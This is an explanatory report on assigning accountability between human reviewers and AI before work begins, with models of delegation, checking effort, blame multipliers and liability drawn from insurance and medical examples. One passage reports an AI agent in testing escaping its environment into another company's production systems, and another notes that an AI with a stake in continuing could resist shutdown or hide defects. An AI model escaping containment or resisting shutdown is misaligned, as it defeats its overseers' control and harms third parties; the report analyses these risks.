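# Assigning accountability between human reviewers and AI before work begins, and its effect on AI use and productivity

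## What it means to assign accountability before AI is used

Organisations that give their staff AI systems need someone to check the output and someone to answer for mistakes that get through. They can assign both roles before work starts, which is called ex ante allocation, or wait until something goes wrong. This choice may affect how people work. Workers who expect to be blamed for an AI system's errors have a reason to avoid using it even when it would help, while those who expect no blame have little reason to check its output. Researchers have studied whether assigning the roles early changes either behaviour and whether the organisation benefits overall, but so far they have mostly tested parts of the question separately.

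In a hypothetical case, an insurance company employs a reviewer to decide household claims and buys an AI from a software vendor. The AI reads each file and drafts a decision letter, which the reviewer can accept, correct or reject. One draft refuses a claim for water damage because the policy excludes slow leaks, but the plumber's report in the file describes a burst pipe, which the policy covers.

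### Five jobs in one claim

Someone has to do the task, check it, approve it, answer for it and bear the legal liability if the policyholder goes to court. These responsibilities could be split among five parties. The AI drafts the letter, the reviewer compares it with the file, a team manager approves large refusals, the head of claims has to explain a wrong refusal to the board and may lose a bonus over it, and the company owes the policyholder the money. The work doesn't require this split, so the company could instead make the reviewer responsible for checking, approving and explaining.

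Accountability means having to answer for an outcome and possibly facing sanctions for it. Liability is accountability that the law enforces, usually through damages. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, here the insurance company. Verification is the effort the reviewer spends looking for errors in the draft. Cranefield (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, takes a wider view of accountability, in which sanctions are a means to learning, trust and better behaviour later. The narrower sense suits a question about incentives, because the prospect of a sanction might deter a reviewer from using AI.

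Lawyers drew most of these distinctions long before AI. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) borrows four senses of responsibility from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: a party can be a cause of an outcome, hold a role with tasks or duties attached, be legally liable, or be morally responsible. A party can be responsible in one sense without being responsible in the others. Overlooking the plumber's report makes the reviewer a cause of the wrong refusal, but a negligence claim also requires that she owed the policyholder a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covers. The law can also make an employer pay damages for an employee's civil wrong, so the reviewer may be accountable to her employer for an error that the employer has to pay for.

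### Why an AI cannot answer for its errors

An AI can do the drafting, and other software can do some of the checking and approving, but answering for the work and being liable for it are different. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, because no legal system treats it as a person and because it cannot choose to act differently.

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) starts from Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. A language model can produce an explanation on request, but nobody can sue it, imprison it or make it feel remorse.

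Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) that a scientist who loosens a quality check to make a failed simulation look successful knows she may face consequences later, and that this knowledge influences her before she acts. If an AI takes the same shortcut, engineers can retrain it, restrict its tools or switch it off afterward. These measures change the AI but don't give it anything to lose when it makes the choice.

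DeBardeleben applies this to a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben argues that saying the model "went rogue" puts accountability in the wrong place. OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its refusals, and relied on containment that failed.

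One reply is that courts fine companies even though companies can't feel pain either. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, answer that a fine works on a company only because it affects people who stand to lose by it, and a robot contains no such people. The other reply is that a future AI might come to care about its own reputation or continued operation. DeBardeleben accepts that this is possible but thinks the risks would outweigh the benefits, since a system with something to protect also has a reason to resist shutdown or hide its defects.

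If the insurance company announces that "the AI is accountable" for its drafts, this can only mean that either the deployer or the vendor promises to answer for errors within a stated scope. If the announcement names neither, no one has made that promise.

### Delegating the answer along with the task

Responsibility-aware delegation means deciding at the same time what to hand to an AI, who will check its work, and who will answer for its errors. The phrase is not an established research term. It combines an old idea about delegation with a newer concern, the responsibility gap.

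*The Start Button Problem* (2025) describes traditional delegation as passing both power over a task and responsibility for carrying it out from one person to another. It questions whether starting an AI system fits this pattern, because the system cannot refuse.

Allocating tasks does not by itself assign accountability. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) derive the condition under which a firm lowers its costs by moving a task from a person to an AI, counting the risk of unreliable output, legal trouble and lost reputation as part of the AI's cost. They acknowledge that the model does not fully explain how firms divide decision rights and accountability between people and AI. That is a large omission for the claims office, because the reviewer may decline to use the AI even if it is the cheaper choice on every file.

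*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, offers the closest existing framework. It defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. Much of the framework covers what the parties must agree before work begins, including monitoring and penalties. Under the framework, a delegator should hand over a task only when someone can verify the result precisely. If nobody can, the delegator splits the task into pieces that can be checked with the means available. In the claims office, "decide whether to refuse" is hard to verify, but a reviewer can quickly check the answer to "name the policy clause and the page of the file that supports each fact".

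Accountability in this scheme follows the chain of contracts. If A hires B and B hires C, then A holds B liable for C's failure, and B has to recover the loss from C. This rule is harder to apply to long chains, because a user can hardly audit every subcontractor. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority.

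The framework is a design proposal, aimed largely at markets in which AI agents hire one another. It is hard to reconcile with the argument about sanctions because it has AI agents assume liability and put up money against failure. If an AI has nothing to lose, both the money and the liability must be its owner's. The framework still works on that reading, but a person or company must be liable for each agent in the chain.

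### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the usual name to the worry that nobody can fairly answer for a machine. Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they could control. For ordinary machines, this means the operator is responsible when the machine runs to specification, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. This division fails when a machine learns during use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn, and no one else had enough control over it to be responsible by the ordinary standard.

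In a footnote, Matthias considers the natural remedy, having a human expert verify every output and take responsibility for it, but rejects it. His example is a system that detects lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, and he remarks that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. This is convincing for a rural clinic but less so for an insurance office that already employs reviewers, where an AI can save time as long as checking a draft takes less work than writing one. Still, the footnote shows the remedy's limit, since a reviewer who has to verify everything is back to doing the whole job.

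Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think Matthias's gap, which concerns culpability, is only part of the problem. They add three others. People may be unable to explain their own decisions to each other, officials may be unable to explain theirs to the public, and those who build or use a system may lack the awareness or motivation to prevent harm, which they call a gap in "active responsibility". They also point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced culpability gaps long before machines could learn, because so many people were involved. They worry that people who can legitimately escape blame have less reason to take care.

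Other philosophers deny that AI leaves a gap in responsibility. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI brings an abundance of it. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a mirage, arguing that an AI cannot hold any accountability, so designers, deployers and operators keep all of theirs, including the operators' duty to verify. The insurance company can use these arguments to identify who could be accountable, but not to decide how to divide accountability among them.

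Champagne and Tonkens proposed an early form of assigning accountability in advance. Writing about autonomous weapons, they suggested filling the responsibility gap by having a person of high enough standing agree beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the robots do. The person would accept this as a condition of holding the office, even with no other causal link to the act. They call this "blank check" responsibility. Robert Sparrow had already pointed out the drawback, which is that officers would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

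Blame also implies fault. A commander who took every reasonable precaution is not at fault, and signing an agreement does not change that. The agreement can settle who must explain a failure, who pays for it and who bears an agreed penalty. A claims department needs to settle those questions, but it can't count on its policy to control whom colleagues and customers blame.

### Five ways to allocate

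Suppose the AI also drafts a refusal from last year's policy wording because the vendor has not loaded the new one. The reviewer has no way of seeing this mistake, since nothing in the file or on the screen reveals it. The main ways of allocating accountability treat the two errors differently.

| Allocation | Burst pipe, which the file shows | Old wording, which the reviewer cannot see |
|---|---|---|
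| Reviewer answers for everything | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| Reviewer answers only for a defined check | Reviewer, if the check includes the facts of the claim | Someone else, if the company names anyone |
| Deployer answers if the reviewer did the check | Company; the reviewer if she skipped the check | Company; the reviewer may lose protection if she skipped the check |
| Vendor answers within a stated scope | Vendor, if the scope includes reading files correctly | Vendor, if the scope includes current wording |
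| Nothing assigned | Whoever the company or a court settles on later | Whoever the company or a court settles on later |

Making the reviewer accountable for everything has the advantage that a named person always answers for the work. But Porter and colleagues describe how that person can become a "liability sink", the nearest human who absorbs the liability for a system that others designed, bought and configured. They give four criteria for a fair role: it should be clearly stated, suited to the context, achievable with the person's ability and support, and free of conflict with her other duties. Making her answer for the old wording fails the third criterion, and a daily quota that leaves no time to open the plumber's report would fail the fourth.

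A defined check gives the reviewer narrower responsibility. The company might tell her to compare every fact in the draft with the documents, confirm that the clause the AI cites applies, and pass refusals of large claims to a manager. She is then accountable for missing the burst pipe but not for the draft's wording. Unless the company also says who is accountable for errors outside the check, it protects the reviewer but leaves the policyholder with no one assigned to answer for those errors.

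When the company deploying the AI accepts responsibility on condition that the reviewer did the check, it covers that remainder itself. It also covers honest misses, since a reviewer who opened the plumber's report and misread it has still done what the company asked. Unlike the defined check, this arrangement rewards effort rather than results. The company therefore needs records detailed enough to show whether a reviewer read the file or just clicked through it.

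A vendor's promise helps the reviewer only if the insurance company passes some of the protection on to her. Contractual duties apply between the parties to the contract, as Porter and colleagues note, and outsiders can rarely rely on them. The policyholder would therefore pursue the insurance company, which would try to recover from the vendor. Companies can combine a defined check, their own backing and a vendor's promise, and actual policies and laws often mix such elements.

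The remaining possibility is that nobody decides who is accountable. *What's my role?* (2024) lists three ways in which responsibilities attached to a role can fail: nobody assigns them, two parties receive the same one, or nobody communicates them. An allocation that the reviewer has never heard of cannot change how she works. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "authority confusion" for doubt about who owns the final decision. The reviewer may still be held responsible despite this doubt. In the four studies of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants put more responsibility on a person working with an AI than on one working with another person.

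### Three kinds of non-use

A bad allocation of accountability might lead to non-use, which means not consulting an available AI, or setting its output aside, when using it would improve the result or save effort. Rejecting a bad draft therefore doesn't count as non-use.

In the claims office, the reviewer might never open the tool, which login records would show. She might open it and override a draft that was right. Override counts show how often she disagrees, but someone has to check the claims afterwards to learn whether she or the draft was right. Or she might work through the whole file as if the draft did not exist and then accept it, so the company pays for the AI and saves none of her time. This repeated work is the hardest to detect because only the time she spends on each file reveals it, while the other records show her opening every draft and agreeing with most of them.

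The opposite failure is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, warns that teams either delegate too little and waste the AI's potential or delegate too much and let unreviewed work through, and that neither failure is visible until its consequences appear. A way of assigning accountability that reduces one failure could worsen the other, so a rise in AI use doesn't by itself show that the company has gained.

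People also avoid AI for different reasons. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) summarises work by Lubars and Tan that explains the choice to delegate by motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. Risk-averse non-use is avoidance out of fear of the personal consequences of an error. The reviewer may think the draft is probably right, and even that it is more reliable than her own reading, but still prefer to rely on her own reading because she expects her manager to forgive her own mistakes more readily. The blame multiplier is how many times more a worker suffers for an error made with AI than for the same error made without it.

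A distrustful reviewer, by contrast, believes the draft is likely to be wrong. One who lacks skill cannot get a good draft out of the tool or cannot judge the one she gets. A cautious reviewer may be correct, because the AI is weak on that type of claim or because a wrong refusal would do enough harm to justify a full second look. Her caution does not count as non-use. Justified caution can be hard to tell from non-use, however. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) criticises commanders who choose a slower or less discriminating human process over a more precise AI-enabled one, and so accept avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety". But the AI option in that example is also less proven, and a commander could reasonably object to it for that reason.

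One way to separate the motives for not using AI is to ask what would change the behaviour. Evidence that the AI is accurate should lead a distrustful reviewer to use it more, and training should do the same for an unskilled one. A risk-averse reviewer should use it more when the company changes who answers for errors, even if the tool, the training and the claims stay the same. Asking reviewers directly is less reliable, because "I don't trust it" can mean that they distrust the software or that they think their manager may not back them when it fails. Formal models such as *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) treat the worker's decision as a joint choice of how much to delegate and how carefully to check.

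## When it pays a worker to avoid a useful AI tool

A reviewer who expects blame for an AI's errors may still have a reason to use it. Her manager can also blame her for errors she makes without the AI, so if it helps her make fewer errors, it should lower her risk of blame. Whether she would avoid it anyway depends on how her options compare, including how carefully she would check the AI's work.

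*Delegation and Verification Under AI*, by Lingxiao Huang, Wenyang Xiao and Nisheeth Vishnoi, models this choice with one worker, one task and one AI. It assumes the worker knows how accurate the AI is and does whatever is best for her.

### The model

The worker chooses d, the probability that she hands the task to the AI, and s, the effort she spends checking the output. Both range from 0 to 1. If she finds an error, she discards the output and does the task herself.

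The task can succeed because she does it by hand and gets it right, because the AI gets it right, or because she catches the AI's error and then gets the task right herself. Adding up these probabilities gives the overall chance of success:

p(d, s) = (1 − d) p_w + d p_a + d (1 − p_a) φ(s) p_w

Here p_w is the worker's chance of success by hand, p_a is the AI's, and φ(s) is the chance that she catches an AI error with effort s. With no effort she catches nothing, and each additional bit of effort helps less than the one before. In the paper's main example, p_w is 0.75 and p_a is 0.65. If she caught every AI error, the success rate would reach about 91%, because she would redo by hand everything the AI got wrong. This is somewhat optimistic, because the model assumes that she does as well on those tasks as on any others, but a claim that the AI gets wrong may also be hard for her.

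Doing the task by hand costs the worker C_w in time and effort, running the AI costs C_a, and checking its output costs C_v(s). If she catches an error, she has to redo the work, which costs another C_w. Delegating a task therefore costs C_a + C_v(s) + C_w (1 − p_a) φ(s) on average. Her overall expected cost is the average of this amount and C_w, weighted by how likely she is to delegate.

In the model, accountability affects how much success and failure are worth. The worker gains b from a success and loses ℓ from a failure, so her utility is b p − ℓ (1 − p) − cost, where p is the probability of success. The company's utility has the same form, but its values for success and failure differ and it includes only a fraction ξ of the worker's cost.

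| | Worker | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a success | 8 | 14 |
| Loss from a failure | 6 | 12 |
| Share of the worker's cost that counts | All | 0.3 |

The company has more at stake in whether the claim is right, but the worker puts in more of the effort, so a choice that is good for her can be bad for the company.

### Why behaviour jumps

For any given level of checking, the worker's utility rises or falls in a straight line as d increases. If delegating one claim in ten helps her, delegating all ten helps her ten times as much. She therefore does all the work by hand, delegates all of it and checks, or delegates all of it without checking.

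Her choice depends on how quickly she works by hand and how reliably she spots errors, which the example measures from 0 to 1. By the paper's formulas, a quick reviewer with a manual cost of 0.9 does every claim by hand if her checking reliability is below 0.39. Just above that point, she delegates every claim and puts about 80% of the maximum effort into checking. A slower reviewer with a manual cost of 2.5 always delegates, but checks only if her reliability is above 0.18.

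A short training course could therefore take a reviewer from ignoring the AI to using it on every file. In practice the change would probably be less abrupt. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that grows with the square of the amount delegated, some workers delegated only part of their work, although the three main patterns remained.

### The gain from not checking

The value of unchecked delegation follows from comparing two cases. If the worker delegates everything and checks nothing, her utility is b p_a − ℓ (1 − p_a) − C_a. If she works by hand, it is b p_w − ℓ (1 − p_w) − C_w. Subtracting the second from the first gives her gain:

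(b + ℓ)(p_a − p_w) + C_w − C_a

The first term is the change in accuracy multiplied by her total stake in the outcome, and the rest is the effort she saves. In the example, the AI costs nothing to run and is ten percentage points less accurate than she is, so the first term is 14 × (−0.10) = −1.4. She gains from delegating without checking whenever the effort of doing the task by hand exceeds 1.4.

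For the slower reviewer, the gain is 2.5 − 1.4 = 1.1. The company has 26 at stake and counts only 0.3 of her saved effort, so its result is −2.6 + 0.75 = −1.85. If she is poor at spotting errors, she will approve drafts unread even though the company would prefer her to ignore the AI. Huang and colleagues call this "rational over-delegation", and it can happen even when the worker is neither lazy nor too trusting of the software.

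### When a larger penalty favours the AI

Suppose the company responds by raising the penalty for errors, ℓ, for all work, with or without AI. Delegating to the AI without checking its output becomes less attractive, because the AI is less accurate than the reviewer. She could then go back to working by hand or start checking, and the larger penalty pushes her towards whichever leads to errors less often.

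If she checks the AI's work and catches a share φ of its errors, the success rate is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.75 × φ, or 0.65 + 0.2625φ. This exceeds her manual rate of 0.75 when φ is above about 0.38. A larger penalty then makes using the AI and checking it more attractive relative to working by hand, while below that catch rate it does the opposite. For example, adding 10 to the penalty makes using and checking the AI 0.575 more attractive relative to manual work at a catch rate of 60%, but 0.475 less attractive at 20%.

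A larger penalty also raises the catch rate, because a reviewer with more to lose checks harder. This may raise the rate above the 38% threshold, but in the example, a reviewer with reliability below about 0.31 can't reach it even at full effort. If the penalty is large enough, such a reviewer will avoid the AI, which is the right choice for accuracy. When the AI is at least as accurate as the reviewer, there is no threshold, and a larger penalty never favours manual work.

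The paper applies the model to one clinician from a dataset of chest X-ray readings. Over 38 cases, the clinician matched the expert diagnosis 44.7% of the time alone and 39.5% of the time with the AI. The AI alone matched it 36.8% of the time. This implies that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, but needed to catch 28% to do as well as when working unaided. The model therefore puts the clinician in the manual group.

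Huang and colleagues present this as an illustration of how to fit the model to data. It provides little evidence about non-use, because they left out the cases in which the clinician overrode a correct AI reading. The model can't represent these cases because its workers never reject a correct output. The clinician also spent more time per case with the AI than without it, and the model shows a time saving only after a correction for time spent entering results.

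In this calculation, however, blaming a worker equally for all errors does not by itself deter her from using an AI that, with her review, makes fewer errors than she does alone.

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) reports a similar result from a model of legal liability, in which a user can buy predictions from an AI manufacturer. She is liable for the full cost of any error if she doesn't buy them, and for all or part of it if she does. The AI is always worth something to her, because it reduces errors and never adds to her liability for the ones that remain.

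### The blame multiplier

In both models, a worker loses no more from an AI-assisted error than from an ordinary one. Adding a blame multiplier, m, makes a larger loss possible. She loses ℓ from an error made without AI and m times ℓ from one made with AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer gets 10% of claims wrong by hand and 6% wrong when she checks an AI's drafts. She loses 100 for each error made by hand and m times as much for each error made with the AI. The AI also saves her time worth 2 per claim, after allowing for the checking. Her average loss per claim is therefore 10 by hand and 6m − 2 with the AI. If she is blamed equally for both kinds of error (m = 1), her loss with the AI is 4, so she uses it. The two options are equal at m = 2, and above that she avoids the AI even though it would cut her errors by 40%.

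In general, she avoids the AI once m exceeds the ratio of the two error rates plus a term for the time saved:

m > e_0 / e_1 + t / (e_1 ℓ)

Here e_0 and e_1 are the error rates without and with the AI, and t is the value of the time saved. In the example, the limit is 1.67 + 0.33 = 2. The time saved matters less as the penalty grows. If the penalty for an error were 10, she would accept a multiplier of up to 5, but if it were 1,000, the limit would be 1.7. Unequal blame should therefore do the most damage in jobs where mistakes already have serious consequences for the person who makes them.

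When the multiplier is so high that the worker avoids the AI, the company gets 100 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims instead of 60. If each one costs it 500, and it values her time as she does, it loses 22,000. With a multiplier of 2.5, she saves herself only 3,000 in expected costs by avoiding the AI. The company could pay her slightly more than 3 per claim to use the tool and still gain nearly 19,000, but she could collect that payment for drafts she hadn't read. Lowering the multiplier below 2 avoids this problem because she would then use the tool without the payment.

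Real multipliers are hard to estimate, but *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* gives a rough range. Participants read about mistakes in processing bank loans and rated a person working with an AI 1.16 to 1.28 times as responsible as someone with a human teammate. Even a multiplier of 1.28 would not deter the reviewer in the example from using the AI. It would deter her if the AI reduced her error rate only from 10% to 9.5%.

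However, these ratings are a poor proxy for m. They measure opinions about a hypothetical case, and a manager's sanctions may not be proportional to them. They also compare a person working with an AI to a person who shares responsibility with a human colleague. Someone who works alone has nobody to share it with, so the gap between working alone and working with an AI could be smaller or even reversed.

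### Other ways to deter a worker

A worker can avoid a more accurate AI even if the multiplier is 1, because its errors may be rarer but more severe. Suppose that with the AI the reviewer makes an ordinary error on 5% of claims, losing 100 each time, and a severe error on 1%, losing 800 each time. Her average loss per claim is 5 + 8 − 2 = 11, compared with 10 by hand, so she avoids the AI even though it reduces errors from 10% to 6% of claims. If severe errors hurt the company in the same proportion, avoiding the AI is also better for the company. Her avoidance becomes a problem when the penalty is out of proportion to the harm, for instance because a newspaper reports one strange AI mistake while many ordinary mistakes go unnoticed.

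Uncertainty about blame can also deter the reviewer from using the AI. Suppose she thinks her manager is equally likely to treat an AI-assisted error like any other or to punish it four times as harshly. The average multiplier is 2.5, which is enough to deter her. If the company intended to treat errors equally all along, it could bring her back to the AI by saying so beforehand, provided she believes it. But the benefit depends on what the company promises. If she had expected equal treatment and the company announced a multiplier of 3, the clear policy would make her stop using the AI.

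Finally, colleagues or managers may think less of workers for using AI, whether or not it leads to an error. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), evaluators marked workers down more for adopting three additional AI recommendations than for one wrong answer. In the running example, such a penalty would apply to every claim the reviewer handles with AI. With equal blame for errors, a penalty above 6 per claim would deter the reviewer from using the tool. A promise to treat AI-assisted errors fairly would not remove this penalty.

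### Removing the blame removes the checking

Telling reviewers that they won't be held responsible for the AI's errors would end their fear of blame, but it would also weaken their reason to check. The running example shows how much once it includes unchecked use. Suppose that the AI's drafts are wrong 12% of the time, that checking halves this to 6%, and that checking costs the reviewer 1 per claim. Skipping the check therefore saves her 3 per claim instead of 2. Her average cost per claim is then:

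| Blame multiplier | By hand | AI, checked | AI, unchecked | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −2 | −3 | Approves drafts unread |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 9 | Uses the AI and checks |
| 2.5 | 10 | 13 | 27 | Works by hand |

She uses the AI and checks it only if the multiplier is between about 0.17 and 2. If she is fully protected from blame, she approves drafts with a 12% error rate, which is worse than having no AI. So a company that wants to stop risk-averse workers from avoiding AI should reduce blame for AI-assisted errors towards the level for other errors, but not remove it.

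The model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* behaves the same way. With the highest checking reliability and the original penalty of 6, the slower reviewer catches 58% of the AI's errors and gets 80% of claims right. With no penalty, she catches 36% and gets just under 75% right, slightly fewer than by hand. She still checks a little because she gains from success. Without that gain or a penalty, she would not check at all, since catching an error would only mean she had to redo the claim.

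Obidzinski and Oytana find a trade-off in making users liable. A user who bears more of the liability checks harder but is willing to pay less for the AI, while one who bears none makes no effort. When users judge the AI's accuracy correctly, the best rule in their model is to make the user fully liable, because the manufacturer then has to compensate her with a lower price. An employee usually gets no such compensation when her employer makes her accountable for a new tool, so this conclusion doesn't apply directly to the workplace. Models of physicians' liability involve the same trade-off, with a court in place of the manager.

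Users who overestimate the AI check too little even when they are fully liable. Shifting some liability to the manufacturer can then help, but it can also backfire because it gives users less reason to check.

### Better AI makes checking harder to sustain

The range of workable multipliers shifts as the AI improves. If the AI in the example made a tenth as many errors, 1.2% unchecked and 0.6% checked, the reviewer would check only if the multiplier were above about 1.67. Under equal blame, which was enough before, she would now approve everything unread, because checking would prevent an error in only six of every 1,000 claims, too few to justify her time.

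Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version of this for pay. They consider a reviewer whose effort the employer can't see and whose pay depends only on whether her final answers are right. If pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers, the minimum needed to keep her checking is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate, so cutting the AI's errors to a tenth multiplies that minimum by ten. More elaborate formulas, including bonuses for high overall accuracy and random spot checks of her answers, may slow the rise in pay as the AI improves but can't stop it. The result extends Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's earlier work on the "human-AI contracting paradox", which Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes for managers.

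In an earlier model, Athey, Bryan and Gans (*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*) found that a firm that needs its staff to make an effort may choose to invest less in the AI's reliability. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025) found that people did try less hard when the AI was confident, but that this made their own judgement only slightly less precise.

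To fix this, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer deliberately plant wrong AI outputs in a small share of tasks whose right answers it already knows, and pay the reviewer a bonus each time she corrects one. Her reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants, even if the AI rarely fails by itself. In the paper's simplest case, her chance of catching an error equals the share of planted tasks multiplied by the value of the bonus to her. For example, planting errors in 5% of tasks with a bonus worth 10 would lead her to catch half of all errors.

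This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. An insurer could reuse old AI mistakes that its staff had corrected, which would look natural but might run out. It would also have to make sure a planted refusal never reached a policyholder.

### What the company can change

Huang and colleagues test several other measures in their model, and most help with some workers but do harm with others. Improving the AI, for example, can lower the company's utility. When the AI is right 65% of the time, a reviewer with a manual cost of 1 who is very poor at spotting errors works by hand, and the company's utility is 7.2. When the AI improves to 70%, it becomes worthwhile for her to delegate without checking, and the company's utility falls to 6.2. It doesn't recover until the AI reaches about 74%.

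Paying for success also has mixed effects. In the model, only the sum of b and ℓ affects the worker's choices, so a reward for correct work motivates checking as much as an equal penalty for errors. A company can therefore encourage careful reviewing without frightening its reviewers. But some of the money goes to people whose behaviour doesn't change. If the company transfers one unit of its gain from each success to the reviewer with the manual cost of 1, she still works by hand and the company loses 0.75 per task. Tailoring the payment to each worker gives better results in the paper, but partly because of an added assumption that larger payments bring a larger benefit from motivation.

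Rewarding workers for checking looks more promising, but the company has to be able to observe their effort. A payment that covers a fifth of the cost of checking makes more workers check and shrinks the group whose use of AI harms the company. Training can help too. If better checking and faster manual work cost the same to teach, teaching workers to check is usually the cheaper way to bring them up to the company's standard. Time pressure works against these measures. When time is limited, some workers who would have done the task by hand can no longer do so, and they approve the AI's output unread.

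The sizes of these effects mean little, because the numbers in the model were chosen to make the patterns visible. The model also covers only one decision, so nobody in it learns from experience or loses skill by relying on the AI, and no colleague looks at the work afterwards.

The results on rewarding effort do bear on the arrangement in which the deployer answers for errors if the reviewer did the required check. Whether it works depends on when the company looks for skipped checks. Suppose the reviewer counts the effort of a check as a loss of 1, and she loses 100 if the company finds she skipped it. If the company examines the records of a random 5% of files, she loses 5 on average by skipping a check, so she does it. If the company examines records only after an error comes to light, and the AI makes a mistake in one file in 200, she loses at most 0.5 on average by skipping the check,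 so she is better off skipping it.

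## Fear of liability and where blame falls after an error

The reviewer in the insurance example knew how large a penalty she would face for an error made with AI. Real workers have to guess, because the penalty depends on how a manager, a court or the public will judge the error. Most research on these guesses and their accuracy comes from medicine, where one wrong decision can lead to a malpractice suit.

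### Consulting AI when it will probably agree

Dai and Singh, in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, model a physician choosing between a standard and a nonstandard treatment. Their example is ovarian cancer, for which the standard dose of a drug suits most patients but some may need five times as much. The physician has her own view of which dose is right. She can consult an AI, whose recommendation is informative but sometimes wrong, and she is free to ignore it.

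Under current US practice, as they describe it, a physician who gives standard care is largely safe from liability. If she gives nonstandard care and it harms the patient, she may be liable, and the AI's recommendation becomes evidence, which helps her if the AI recommended the nonstandard care and hurts her if it recommended standard care. Consulting the AI can therefore change her liability even when it doesn't change her decision.

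For example, suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, the wrong dose always harms the patient, and the physician intends to give the high dose whatever the AI recommends. If she is 95% sure the high dose is right, the chance that she harms the patient by going against the AI's advice is 5% × 80%, or 4%. If she is only 70% sure, that chance rises to 24%.

In the model, physicians also earn money by using AI. When a physician is almost certain, the fee outweighs the small legal risk, so she consults the AI and ignores its recommendation. When she is less sure, she may avoid consulting it so that no contrary recommendation is on record, even though a second opinion could help the patient most in these cases. She may also follow the AI for legal protection when her own judgement was already good enough.

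A more accurate AI can make the avoidance worse. If the AI in the example were right 95% of the time, the two risks would rise to 4.75% and 28.5%, because a better AI is more likely to have been right when the physician was wrong.

Some commentators want the AI's recommendation to replace the standard of care, so that a physician who followed it would be protected from liability and one who departed from it would be liable for any harm. Dai and Singh find that this rule would make physicians avoid the AI less often for some patients and more often for others. The physician in their model knows which rule applies before she decides whether to consult the AI, so doubt about who will be liable for an error doesn't explain her avoidance, and even a clear rule can give her a reason not to consult it.

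### Liability for biased tools

A US rule issued in 2024 bars hospitals and physicians who take federal money from using clinical algorithms in ways that discriminate against patients. When the Department of Health and Human Services proposed the rule, it said that providers would not be liable for algorithms they had not developed, but could be liable for decisions they made by relying on them. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) examines how such liability affects the patients it is meant to protect.

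In the model, a firm decides how accurate to make an AI for each of two groups of patients. Making it accurate costs more for the disadvantaged group, for instance because there is less data about that group. A physician then decides whether to consult the AI for each patient. If the AI is less accurate for the disadvantaged group, she incurs a penalty whenever she follows a wrong recommendation for a patient in that group.

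In a simplified version of the model that ignores fees and the cost of using the AI, the right treatment is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and the AI is 80% accurate for disadvantaged patients. Without a penalty, the physician gains by consulting the AI whenever she is less than 80% sure of her own choice. With a penalty of 0.5, following the AI is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, so she consults it only when she is less than 70% sure. Disadvantaged patients whose physician is between 70% and 80% sure therefore lose the benefit of the AI, while other patients keep it.

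As the penalty rises, AI use for disadvantaged patients first falls and then recovers. A small penalty deters physicians but gives the firm too little reason to improve the AI. A larger penalty makes it worthwhile for the firm to invest in accuracy for the disadvantaged group and eventually to make the AI equally accurate for everyone, which removes the penalty. In the simplified version, raising the accuracy from 80% to 90% would bring the value of following the AI to 0.85, even with the penalty still in place.

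Legally requiring AI to be equally accurate for both groups does not reliably help them. The firm may comply by making the AI much less accurate for the advantaged group and only slightly more accurate for the other. If physicians also earn fees for using AI, they may then use it inappropriately, and both groups can be worse off.

The two models predict that physicians will avoid the AI for different patients. In the simplified calculation, the physician stops consulting the AI when she is already fairly confident, because it adds least in those cases. In Dai and Singh's model, she avoids it when she is unsure, because she fears a record of having ignored it. A hospital trying to detect this avoidance would have to check either the confident cases or the uncertain ones, depending on what its physicians feared.

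Luan and colleagues leave out malpractice and assume that physicians know how accurate the AI is for each group. They acknowledge that a gap in accuracy may not by itself break the rule. The rule was still in force in October 2026, but a 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing liability for unequal effects. If physicians now expect a small penalty rather than none, that penalty may be in the range where liability deters AI use without improving the tools.

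### What physicians say and do

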